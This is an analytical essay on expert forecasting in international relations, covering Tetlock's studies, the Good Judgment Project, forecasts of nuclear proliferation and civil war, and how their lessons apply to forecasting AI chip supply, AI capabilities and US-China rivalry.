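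Tetlock then looked for what separated good experts from bad ones. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and neither did being on the left or the right, or being a realist or an idealist. Better-known experts did slightly worse. These results make it hard to settle the dispute between IR schools by counting correct forecasts, although Tetlock compared broad outlooks, not particular theories. In the opening chapter, reproduced by AbeBooks, he writes that "what experts think matters far less than how they think", and the clearest difference he found was between foxes and hedgehogs.

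### Were the experts worse than chimps?

The average expert in Tetlock's data scored slightly better than chance, although the popular summary of the book is that experts are worse than dart-throwing monkeys. The critic Louis Menand put it that way in 2005, as quoted in the World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future*. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and deny that the project showed experts to be no better than "dart-tossing chimps".

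A more accurate summary than the chimpanzee joke is that specialists struggled to beat outsiders from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock himself helped to spread the joke. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) called the average expert "only a bit better" than the chimpanzee, and said that the less accurate of two groups of experts would have lost to it rather soundly.

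The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock's comparison of experts with random guessing was unfair. In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he argues that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, such as those every expert would answer the same way. Caplan replies that experts do best, compared with random guessing, on exactly those questions. Tetlock also made it easier to guess correctly at random by dividing the possible answers into three sensible ranges. If he had asked for a growth rate without offering ranges, a random guesser might have answered a million per cent.

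Caplan's point matters because the mix of questions has a large effect on the scores. Suppose an expert does only as well as the chimp on 50 hard questions, averaging 0.67 on the scale used above, and then answers 50 easy ones almost perfectly. The expert's overall average falls to about 0.33 while the chimp's stays at 0.67, so the same expert now looks twice as good as chance. Tetlock accepts the general problem, saying in Wharton Magazine's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that researchers can make people look bad by asking intractable questions or good by asking easy ones.

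However, easy questions would also have raised extrapolation's score. If every expert agrees that France and Germany will not go to war next year, a rule that predicts no change gets that right too. Caplan's objection therefore applies to the comparison with random guessing but not to the comparison with extrapolation, which most of the experts lost.

Caplan also stresses a result that most readers missed: the Berkeley psychology undergraduates who answered some of Tetlock's questions did far worse than the experts and far worse than chance. Collins writes that anyone dismayed by the experts after reading the book should be even more afraid of the general public's forecasts. Apparently a little knowledge helps a lot, and the returns then fall quickly. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that they begin to fall at about the level of an attentive reader of a high-quality news outlet.

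Another possible excuse is that the experts were answering a survey with nothing at stake, often on subjects outside their field. Collins thinks this explains some of the errors, but points out that it does not explain why they did so poorly on their own subjects.

### Why a strong theory can hurt

Hedgehogs did worse than foxes mainly because they predicted too much change and were too sure about it. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that hedgehogs gave more outcomes a probability of 0% or 100%, and were wrong more often than right when they were boldest. Relying on a single theory encourages this, because someone who believes one force drives world politics can see where it leads and has little reason to consider forces that might delay or reverse it.

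Hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own specialism than outside it, while foxes forecast better inside theirs. This is probably because a specialist with one big idea has more facts to fit into it and can build a more convincing case for an extreme forecast. Hedgehogs with extreme political views did especially badly, and their longer-range forecasts in their own fields were notably weak.

John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, noticed something similar in his own agency. According to a seminar transcript from Edge (2015), the analysts who were quickest to see that East Germany was disintegrating were new to the subject, and the experienced analysts were slowest. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody scored the analysts.

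Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock measured this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much new evidence should change a belief. Before each outcome was known, he asked experts how likely that outcome would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. From their answers, he could calculate how much confidence in their own view they should gain or lose once they knew the outcome.

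Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory under which an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the chance is 30% under the rival theory. If the event does not happen, the expert's confidence should fall to 36% according to Bayes' theorem. When their forecasts failed, foxes lowered their confidence by an average of 59% of the amount the theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In this example, the fox's confidence would fall to about 54% and the hedgehog's to about 72%.

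When their forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs raised their confidence by 80% of the correct amount, and foxes by 60%. So hedgehogs made most of the correct update after a success but little of it after a failure. If the expert in the example makes a successful forecast and then a failed one with the same odds, correct updating would leave confidence at 63%. A fox would end at about 65%, and a hedgehog at about 83%, more confident than at the start.

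### How experts defended failed forecasts

In articles published in 1998 and 1999, and later in the book, Tetlock studied how experts avoided changing their minds. Most people who had forecast badly argued that their theory was sound and gave other reasons for the failure. LeCompte lists seven such arguments from the book, and the table gives a Cold War example of each. The 1991 coup example comes from Tetlock's experts, and the others illustrate how the other arguments can work.

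| Defence | Cold War example |
|---|---|
| The condition was not met | Waltz wrote that the Cold War would last as long as bipolarity did. His defenders can say that bipolarity ended. |
| An outside shock intervened | Specialists who expected the Soviet system to endure can blame the fall in 1986 in the price of oil, its main export. |
| It almost happened | Experts who thought in 1988 that the Communist Party would keep power argued that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. |
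| The forecast was right but early | Amalrik's defenders can say that he was only seven years out. |
| Politics is hopelessly unpredictable | Specialists can say that nobody could have foreseen a leader like Gorbachev. |
| It was the right mistake | Officials who still distrusted Gorbachev in 1989 can say that it was safer to overestimate Moscow than to underestimate it. |
| It was bad luck | Someone who gave the Soviet collapse a 5% chance can say that such things happen one time in twenty. |

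Any of these arguments may be correct in a given case. The plotters of 1991 might well have succeeded with more resolve, or if the army had obeyed orders to fire on the crowds. The defences become suspect when people use them only in their own favour. An expert who had correctly forecast the fall of the Party could just as reasonably have said, "I was nearly wrong, because the coup nearly worked." Tetlock found that experts seldom said this, and he titled the 1998 article "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". Collins adds that experts who excused their own forecasts as near misses almost never accepted the same excuse from their rivals.

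Tetlock also tested whether the excuses could close the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. He adjusted the scores to give credit for near misses, hard questions, erring on the side of safety and bold forecasts that came true. Near-miss credit helped the hedgehogs most because they had more misses, but they matched the foxes only when the adjustments were implausibly large. Bad luck is also a weaker excuse for thousands of forecasts than for one, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out.

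Experts were just as selective about evidence on the past. For the 1999 article, Tetlock gave specialists made-up reports of documents newly found in Soviet archives, and varied whether the documents supported or contradicted the specialists' views. The specialists judged the research methods more harshly when they disliked the findings. In 2001 Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow, one of realism's critics in the dispute over 1989, published experiments on whether history could have turned out differently. Experts who valued simple, general explanations were more likely to reject alternative outcomes that threatened a law they believed in.

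Many experts also recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes.

### Scenarios and the limits of open-mindedness

Being a fox has its own dangers, and Tetlock's experiments on them are relevant to the proposal by Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber that IR scholars should write scenarios. Scenario writers hope that imagining several futures will make people less dogmatic. Tetlock tested this with questions such as whether Canada would break up, which he asked around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence.

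When Tetlock asked experts for the chances that Canada would break up or stay together, their answers added up to 100%, as they should. When he split these possibilities into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness between the sides, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible on its own, and foxes were better at finding reasons why each could happen.

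Making people adjust their answers to add up to 100% did not undo the loss of accuracy. The foxes' adjusted forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, and no better than the hedgehogs'. The hedgehogs mostly dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theory, and their scores did not change. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and scenarios may have other uses, such as preparing a government for surprises. Still, these results are a reason to be wary of estimating probabilities from a set of vivid stories.

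### What hedgehogs are good for

Hedgehogs are much more useful as a group than as individuals. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs make extreme errors in opposite directions, so averaging largely cancels them out. But averaging does not correct a mistake that nearly all of them share, such as expecting the Soviet Union to last.

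Tschoegl and Armstrong think that people who use forecasts already understand this. Tschoegl had worked as an economist for a bank in Tokyo, where fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the likely outcome and the range of possible ones. He and Armstrong write that this habit could fairly be described as consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. The hedgehogs would be useful because they refused to move towards the consensus.

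In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) defended hedgehogs for a different reason. Science rewards people who can explain many facts with a few principles, and foxes take the best parts of such theories without being loyal to any of them. When asked whether foxes would do as well without hedgehogs to borrow from, he said, "Probably not." He also suggested that hedgehogs may be good at asking questions even if they answer them badly.

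The economist John Cochrane argues that Tetlock tested hedgehogs on the wrong task. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), he claims that nobody can do well at unconditional forecasts, but that hedgehogs excel at important conditional ones, such as how much a big stimulus would change economic output. Ray and Russett say much the same about IR theory. Tetlock's scores don't rule this out, because his questions were mostly about what would happen, with no condition attached. But supporting Cochrane's claim would require scoring hedgehogs' conditional forecasts.

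### The Good Judgment Project

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock showed that some people forecast better than others, but he didn't show whether anyone could make forecasters better. He could test this in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five teams competed on hundreds of geopolitical questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which planned to begin with 2,400 volunteers.

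The project won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and three colleagues, its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. That number means little without a comparison to other forecasters. The method beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone without training, by 60%. Tetlock told the Edge seminar that rival teams had suffered from mismanagement, which explains part of the margin over them.

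The project's researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions to test which ones improved accuracy. They credit the result to four things.

- **Selection.** Recruiting and keeping better forecasters gave an advantage of about 10%. Mellers et al. (2014) call part of this "tracking", which meant putting the best performers together in elite teams. These became known as superforecasters.
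- **Training.** A tutorial that took about an hour to read improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole year, according to a passage from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* quoted by Slate Star Codex (2016). Among other things, it taught people to start from a reference class.
- **Teams.** People who worked together or traded in prediction markets, where participants bet on outcomes, did about 10% better than people who worked alone.
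- **Combining forecasts.** Statistical methods of weighting and adjusting the forecasts improved accuracy by about 35% over a plain average.

The statistical method included a step called extremizing, which pushes the average forecast away from 50%. If many people with different evidence each think an event is 70% likely, their combined evidence should justify a forecast above 70%. One common formula replaces the average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). When a is 2, an average of 70% becomes about 84%. Extremizing is a mistake if everyone has read the same newspapers, because their agreement then adds little evidence. Soviet specialists in the 1980s shared many sources and assumptions, so extremizing would have suited their forecasts poorly.

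These experiments are much stronger evidence than the comparison between hedgehogs and foxes, because Tetlock could not randomly assign people to a style of thinking. But they do not show which part of the training worked. Tetlock said in 2015 that finding out would take a larger and more expensive tournament, and that he had only hunches.

The project also asked a different kind of question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most questions looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and that the organisers chose ones to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Tetlock's earlier experts had become less accurate as they looked further ahead, at a rate that varied by subject and region, and he has scored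 only small sets of 10-year and 25-year forecasts. A tournament like this one in 1985 would probably not have asked whether the Soviet Union would survive the next twelve months, since nearly everyone would have put the chance of collapse below 10%.

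## When does theory or expertise beat a base rate?

In Tetlock's first project, specialists struggled to beat well-educated outsiders, and the questions in the later tournament mostly ran for less than a year. This leaves open whether deep knowledge helps with the slow changes that IR theorists care about most, such as which states build nuclear weapons and which borders move. Tetlock had collected some forecasts of such changes in 1988 and 1997, and he could score the last of them in 2022. Researchers on civil war have compared models built on theories of how conflicts escalate with models based only on patterns in data.

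### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Thirteen people made the long-range forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues describe the exercise as a sideline, because few people expected forecasts so far ahead to show any skill. The forecasters estimated the chance that each event would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years, in steps of 10 percentage points.

In both years they judged 21 candidates for nuclear weapons. The list included countries with an active weapons programme, such as North Korea, countries that had abandoned one, such as Sweden, and others that could plausibly build a bomb. A country counted as a nuclear power only if it declared itself one and carried out a test. In 1997 the forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes, including secessions (such as Quebec's from Canada) and transfers of territory between neighbours (such as Ukraine and Russia).

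Tetlock classed people as proliferation specialists if they had worked on nuclear weapons for a good part of their careers or, in 1997, had written about the subject. Four people qualified in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Nine of the 1997 forecasters were specialists on secession and border disputes. The others were highly educated generalists.

Three candidates became declared nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Over 25 years, the answer turned out to be yes for 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions.

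Tetlock and his co-authors compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always forecast no change. The other forecast the base rate for each question's subject and time frame, calculated from the same years that people were forecasting, so it used information nobody had in 1988 or 1997. The table gives average Brier scores over all three time frames (lower is better).

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear proliferation | Border change and secession |
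|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Base rate | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.08 | 0.15 |

On proliferation, the specialists' average error was about 40% lower than the generalists' and half that of the base rate. Nearly all of their advantage over the rules came from the 10-year and 25-year questions. On the five-year questions, the specialists and both rules had average errors of about 0.02, because only one of 42 answers was yes.

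Specialists and generalists were both well calibrated on nuclear proliferation, but specialists did better because they were better at distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Specialists gave the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years an average chance of 72%, while generalists gave them 52%. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

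On borders, specialists and generalists both beat the base rate. The specialists scored slightly worse than the generalists, but the gap was too small to mean anything. Good general knowledge was therefore enough to beat the base rate, and specialising in the subject didn't improve the forecasts further.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured discrimination separately in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. On proliferation, the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 for forecasts five years ahead to 0.97 for forecasts 25 years ahead, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' AUC fell from about 0.86 to about 0.75.

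### How the specialists told the suspects apart

The reply also lists the average chance each group gave each country of going nuclear within 25 years, with the 1988 and 1997 forecasts combined.

| Country | Became a declared nuclear power? | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
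| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Germany | No | 6% | 5% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| South Korea | No | 5% | 10% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Egypt | No | 4% | 8% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |
| 12 other candidates | No | 4% | 8% |

The generalists gave about 50% to each of the first five countries. They knew which countries were suspects, as any attentive newspaper reader would, but could not tell which would succeed. Their average forecasts for these five score 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The specialists' average forecasts score 0.13, even though they did worse than the generalists on Iran.

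In 1997, one forecaster explained the reasoning behind a set of accurate forecasts about nuclear weapons. Many states could build a bomb, the forecaster argued, but powerful forces deterred most of them. South Asia and North Korea were the exceptions because "international sanctions are no match for nationalist passions in those regions". The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think, based on the pattern of forecasts, that this reasoning was common knowledge among specialists and much less familiar to outsiders.

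They also suspect that a few questions could reproduce most of the specialists' skill. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it believe its existence is under threat? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help persuade it to stop? A country is a serious risk if the answer is yes to the first two questions and no to the others.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests why expertise helped in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. As Tetlock and colleagues report, he argues that specialists have an advantage when an outcome's causes are fairly regular. If the causes are very regular, outsiders can forecast just as well, and if they are very irregular, nobody can. A state needs certain materials and skills to build a bomb, and its leaders have to want one enough to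 accept the penalties, whereas borders move for many different reasons. A specialist in secession may also know Quebec well and Sudan hardly at all, so Tetlock's category of expert covered a subject too broad for any one person. Tetlock did not test whether Sudan specialists would have made better forecasts about Sudan.

Treisman adds that regular causes can make a distant outcome easier to forecast than a near one. He finds, for example, that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over the long term.

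Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suspects that the generalists reasoned like neorealists and so overestimated the chance that countries with hostile nuclear-armed neighbours and the means to build a weapon would do so. Neorealists argue that states in an anarchic world need weapons or a protector, come to doubt their protectors, and therefore build their own bombs. If neorealists were right, there should have been many more than nine nuclear-armed states in 2023, perhaps close to the 25 or more that President Kennedy projected in 1963.

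Tetlock and colleagues tested the idea on the eight countries from Iran to Taiwan in the table. The generalists gave six of them, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, a higher chance of going nuclear than the specialists did, and gave a lower chance to the three countries that went nuclear. The researchers take this as support for Solingen and conclude that the better forecasters were more like foxes than neorealist hedgehogs.

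This evidence is weaker than they suggest. The generalists also gave twice the specialists' figure to the 12 other candidates, which were not on the list of neorealist risks. People who knew less would produce the same pattern, because they would stay closer to the middle on every country. Tetlock also asked the 1997 forecasters whether power politics would continue to dominate the world, on a scale from 1 (no) to 9 (yes). The generalists averaged 5.6 and the specialists 5.8, so the generalists were no more realist in outlook, at least on that one question.

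Solingen's point about the theory itself holds up better. In 1993 Waltz expected Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons eventually. Both groups of forecasters were right to give each country a probability of 10% or less. Neorealism explained why a state might want a bomb but offered little guidance on domestic politics, trade, sanctions or the other reasons that states decide against one.

### How far to trust the result

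Tetlock's critics could fairly object that three countries supply all the successes. Tetlock and colleagues' main statistical comparison covered 126 combinations of country, year and time frame, but only ten ended in a yes. Pakistan's tests account for five of the ten. India was a candidate only in 1988, so the specialists' 75% comes from four people at most. Tetlock and his co-authors also acknowledge that specialists will occasionally win by luck if they are compared with generalists on enough subjects.

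Tetlock and his co-authors chose questions on which long-range forecasters had a decent chance. They wanted events that were neither very rare nor common, and several candidates for going nuclear were easy to dismiss. Sceptics say that the specialists merely followed the news more closely. Tetlock and his co-authors answer that the specialists still do better when only the three countries that went nuclear count as hard cases. But that test rewards anyone who gives high probabilities, because every answer is yes. A better defence is that the specialists' lead also survives when the hard cases include Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

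Events could also have turned out worse for the specialists' forecasts. Tetlock and his co-authors rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb between 2008 and 2022, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly because they had rated Iran's chances a little higher. In an imagined arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the advantage shrank but remained. They think it would have vanished quickly if the bomb had spread further.

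Their forecasts of nuclear war are the clearest example of how scores based on a single course of history can mislead. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the generalists would have scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better). Soviet specialists were in a similar position in 1988, after decades of correctly dismissing predictions of collapse.

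### The dispute over civil-war models

Civil war researchers have far more cases, so they can test theory on a larger scale. In 2020 Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis presented a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate and calm down. They reported that it forecast the start of civil wars better than four alternatives that were more mechanical, with an AUC of 0.82 for the next month and 0.85 for the next six months. They concluded that their results gave some support to researchers who doubt that big data can produce good forecasts of violence without theory.

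Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reanalysed Blair and Sambanis's work and came to the opposite conclusion. Their main objection was that Blair and Sambanis had replaced the curve with a smooth one before measuring the area under it. Researchers draw the original curve by lowering the threshold for an alarm step by step and plotting the share of wars caught against the share of false alarms. Civil wars rarely start, so the curve looks like a staircase with a few tall steps. When Beger, Morgan and Ward measured the area under the staircase, as most researchers in the field do, several models without the theory did better.

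They also found that Blair and Sambanis had set up two of the rival models incorrectly and had scored their forecasts for early 2016 by whether a country was at war, when the forecasts were about whether a war would begin. Whether a country is at war is much easier to predict, because most wars under way in one month are still under way in the next.

In *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, Blair and Sambanis (2021) called the criticisms "misguided or inconsequential". They said that all of their critics' conclusions depended on the choice between the two curves, which they described as a minor technical matter. They reported that their model did as well as the alternatives or better on a range of other measures.

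The two sides disagree about which model won, but the size of the difference matters more for forecasters. If a choice about smoothing can reverse the ranking, the models are close and the theory gave no large advantage. "As well as or better" is also a more modest claim than the one in the 2020 article. The theory covered only how particular disputes escalate from month to month, so even a clear win for Blair and Sambanis would have been little evidence about grand theories like neorealism.

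### Why past violence makes theory look useless

In *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) looked at why theory adds so little in such contests. They studied communal violence in West Africa, including clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. They divided the region into squares about 55 kilometres wide and used data from 2012 to 2019 to forecast whether violence would occur in each square in each quarter of 2020.

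Scholars mainly explain this violence by either the environment, including drought and competition for land, or governance, including unfair local government and weak traditional leaders. Mittermaier and Gottwick gave their models data on population and wealth, then added data for each explanation, and then data on past violence. Without the data on past violence, both sets of data improved the forecasts, and the environmental set improved them more. With it, neither set made a real difference. Running the same model twice often changed the score by more than adding the data for either explanation did.

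Their explanation is that past violence already reflects the causes. If drought leads to fighting, a model that uses data on where people have fought already captures much of the effect of drought. The theories could therefore be correct without improving the forecast.

Mittermaier and Gottwick also measured how much each set of data contributed to the full model's predictions. By this measure, governance mattered considerably more than the environment, the reverse of the ranking from the models that left out past violence. Anyone choosing between the theories by forecasting accuracy would have picked a different one depending on the method. Mittermaier and Gottwick conclude that theory does little to improve accuracy but is essential for interpreting a model's predictions.

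Past violence cannot help predict conflict in places that have had none, and governments most want these forecasts. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019) tried to make them for Colombia and Indonesia, using some of the best local data in the developing world. The data included hundreds of risk factors for each district and about two decades of detailed records of violence.

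Their models were good at identifying places where violence was likely in the coming year but bad at predicting new outbreaks or escalation. The most useful risk factors, such as rugged terrain in Colombia and religious and ethnic diversity in Indonesia, hardly change over time. Data on changes in rainfall and commodity prices improved the forecasts little, although many studies have found that such shocks cause violence. Mueller and Rauh (2016) likewise found, when comparing countries, that most factors scholars had identified predicted where conflict would occur but not when. Changes in the mix of newspaper topics predicted timing better.

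Blattman and his co-authors also found that the other risk factors identified the worst places almost as well without the detailed history of violence. So the kind of structural knowledge theorists supply can replace a missing record of past events.

### Conditions under which theory helps

Theory and specialist knowledge add most when forecasters lack a good record of the outcome. In West Africa, a long record of past violence made theories about its causes redundant for forecasting. When a country has never tested a nuclear weapon, forecasters have no record of tests to extrapolate from, so they have to reason about its capabilities and motives.

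Specialists also need a subject with regularities they can learn. Proliferation suited them because a state must complete certain steps before it can test a bomb, and outsiders can observe many of those steps. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, similarly recommends that intelligence analysts start from the base rate and depart from it further when they have more and better evidence, when they know the subject well, and when the subject is predictable. Tetlock's border specialists knew their subject well, as far as he could measure, but it was much less predictable than proliferation.

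A useful theory must also cover the reasons something might not happen. A forecaster who considers only the pressures on states to arm will expect too many to do so. The successful specialists weighed those pressures against sanctions, alliances and domestic politics.

Theory is better at identifying which cases are at risk than at predicting when they will change. The specialist who estimated that North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb did well at both, but the models of Blattman and his co-authors did well only at identifying the cases at risk. Before 1989, Randall Collins also identified the Soviet Union's weakness but expected its collapse to take decades.

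### Chip supply

Questions about AI differ in how well they meet these conditions. The supply of advanced computer chips, which companies need to train and run AI systems, probably comes closest to nuclear proliferation. A country that wants to make such chips in quantity needs specialised machines, trained engineers and factories that take years to build, and a specialist can check which of these it has. A generalist who knows only that the government has announced a huge chip budget may well give every ambitious country the same 50% chance of success.

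The comparison is only an analogy, and experts' advantage may be smaller here than in Tetlock's data. The physics of a simple fission bomb has not changed since 1945, but what counts as an advanced chip changes every few years, and engineers may find a way to work without a machine they lack. Governments can also change export rules overnight. Industry specialists are well placed to forecast whether a country can produce a certain chip by 2030. Their knowledge of manufacturing will help much less in forecasting whether Washington will let a company sell that chip to China next year, because that decision depends on a few leaders.

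Forecasters could also easily repeat the neorealist mistake with AI. Neorealism implies that states that cannot rely on others for security should all want their own supply of chips. By the same reasoning, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should all have built nuclear weapons, but none of them has. A forecaster should ask what building a chip industry would cost each country and whether an ally will sell it what it needs.

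### Technical capability

Forecasters of AI capabilities have plenty of past results to work from, because researchers constantly test AI systems and publish the scores. Like the conflict modellers who have long records of violence to draw on, they should find it hard to beat forecasts based on recent trends, and theories about what AI can never do deserve suspicion.

In forecasting itself, for example, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He suspected they were the wrong tool for the job because they did not seem good at producing original insights. He dropped that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, August 2026), partly because language models had by then solved important open problems in mathematics. Alexander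 (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who simply extended the trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

The trend-followers' dates look about right. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain.

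But forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. Wilson also gives the AI team's score against the professionals for earlier seasons, with zero meaning a tie. It was −8.9 in the last quarter of 2024, −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.0 in the second. Anyone who extended that trend in mid-2025 would have concluded that AI was falling further behind, but by the spring of 2026 the score was −1.25. Extrapolation also fails at turning points, and a theory of what drives progress might help predict one. To earn trust, its supporters would have to say in advance what should slow progress and roughly when, and then forecast more accurately than extrapolation does.

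### Decisions for war

Of the questions about AI geopolitics, whether leaders will start a war over AI most resembles border change, on which specialists had no advantage. There are also no past wars over AI from which to calculate a base rate, but research on the many past crises can improve the initial estimate.

Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, argues that the obvious base rate, how often any two countries fight in a given year, is almost useless. Most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about, so the rate is close to zero. Rao recommends starting from crises, using a database that counts an event as a crisis when leaders see a serious threat, have limited time to respond and face a real chance of fighting. Of the crises since 1945, 17% became full-scale wars and about another quarter led to serious clashes. The share reaching either level varied widely by type of crisis.

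| Type of crisis since 1945 | Led to serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| Began with a violent act | 61% |
| Began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation | 19% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their country's existence | 69% |
| Leaders saw lower stakes | 37% |

A crisis over AI could easily belong to two of these classes at once. Suppose the United States cut off China's remaining supply of advanced chips and China responded with an ultimatum. The crisis would have begun with an economic act, which suggests a figure of about 23%. If Chinese leaders believed that losing the race to AGI would threaten their country's survival, the figure might instead be 69%. Rao gives no figure for crises with both features.

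A theorist could help by working out how leaders would see the stakes rather than assuming the answer. Neorealists would expect leaders to treat a large shift in power as a threat to survival, yet Gorbachev accepted one without going to war. The figures may also exaggerate the effect of high stakes, because researchers who know that a crisis ended in war may be more inclined to judge its stakes existential.

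The figures also apply only once a crisis has begun. If the chance of a crisis over AI in a given year is 5% and the chance that it becomes a full-scale war is 17%, the chance of war that year is a little under 1%. Neither the database nor any theory discussed so far supplies the 5%. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and few of the crises since 1945 were between two nuclear powers.

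Skill at other forecasts does not necessarily fill such a gap. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of being killed by a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference.

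## Which international relations theories lie behind scenarios about AI and great powers?

Writers who forecast how the United States and China will compete over AI have no record of past AI crises to count, so they reason mostly from theory. Few of them name the theory they use, but they disagree about much the same things as international relations scholars did after 1989, such as whether a weaker state gives way to a stronger one and whether leaders can create or end a rivalry by how they talk about it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national-security figures, concludes that the future of AI is unclear enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible, visions" of international security.

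### The race for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) follows about a year later. Superintelligence would then accelerate all of science and technology, including weapons research. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that it "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He wants the United States to stay well ahead of China, spend part of its lead on making the technology safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

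American politicians have taken up the premise. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation in its 2024 annual report to Congress was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used the vocabulary of polarity when he wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the world would be unipolar at least for a while, and that the leader might turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

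Like a realist, Aschenbrenner expects the distribution of power to decide who gets their way. But his forecast also requires China to accept terms from a much stronger rival, and many realists expect states to resist such rivals. Waltz forecast in 1993 that a counterweight to the United States would form, but none did for many years, which favours Wohlforth's view that a large enough lead makes resistance too difficult. But by Layne's reasoning, a lead is easier to resist while it is still forming, as it would be during a race to superintelligence, so China would have time to respond.

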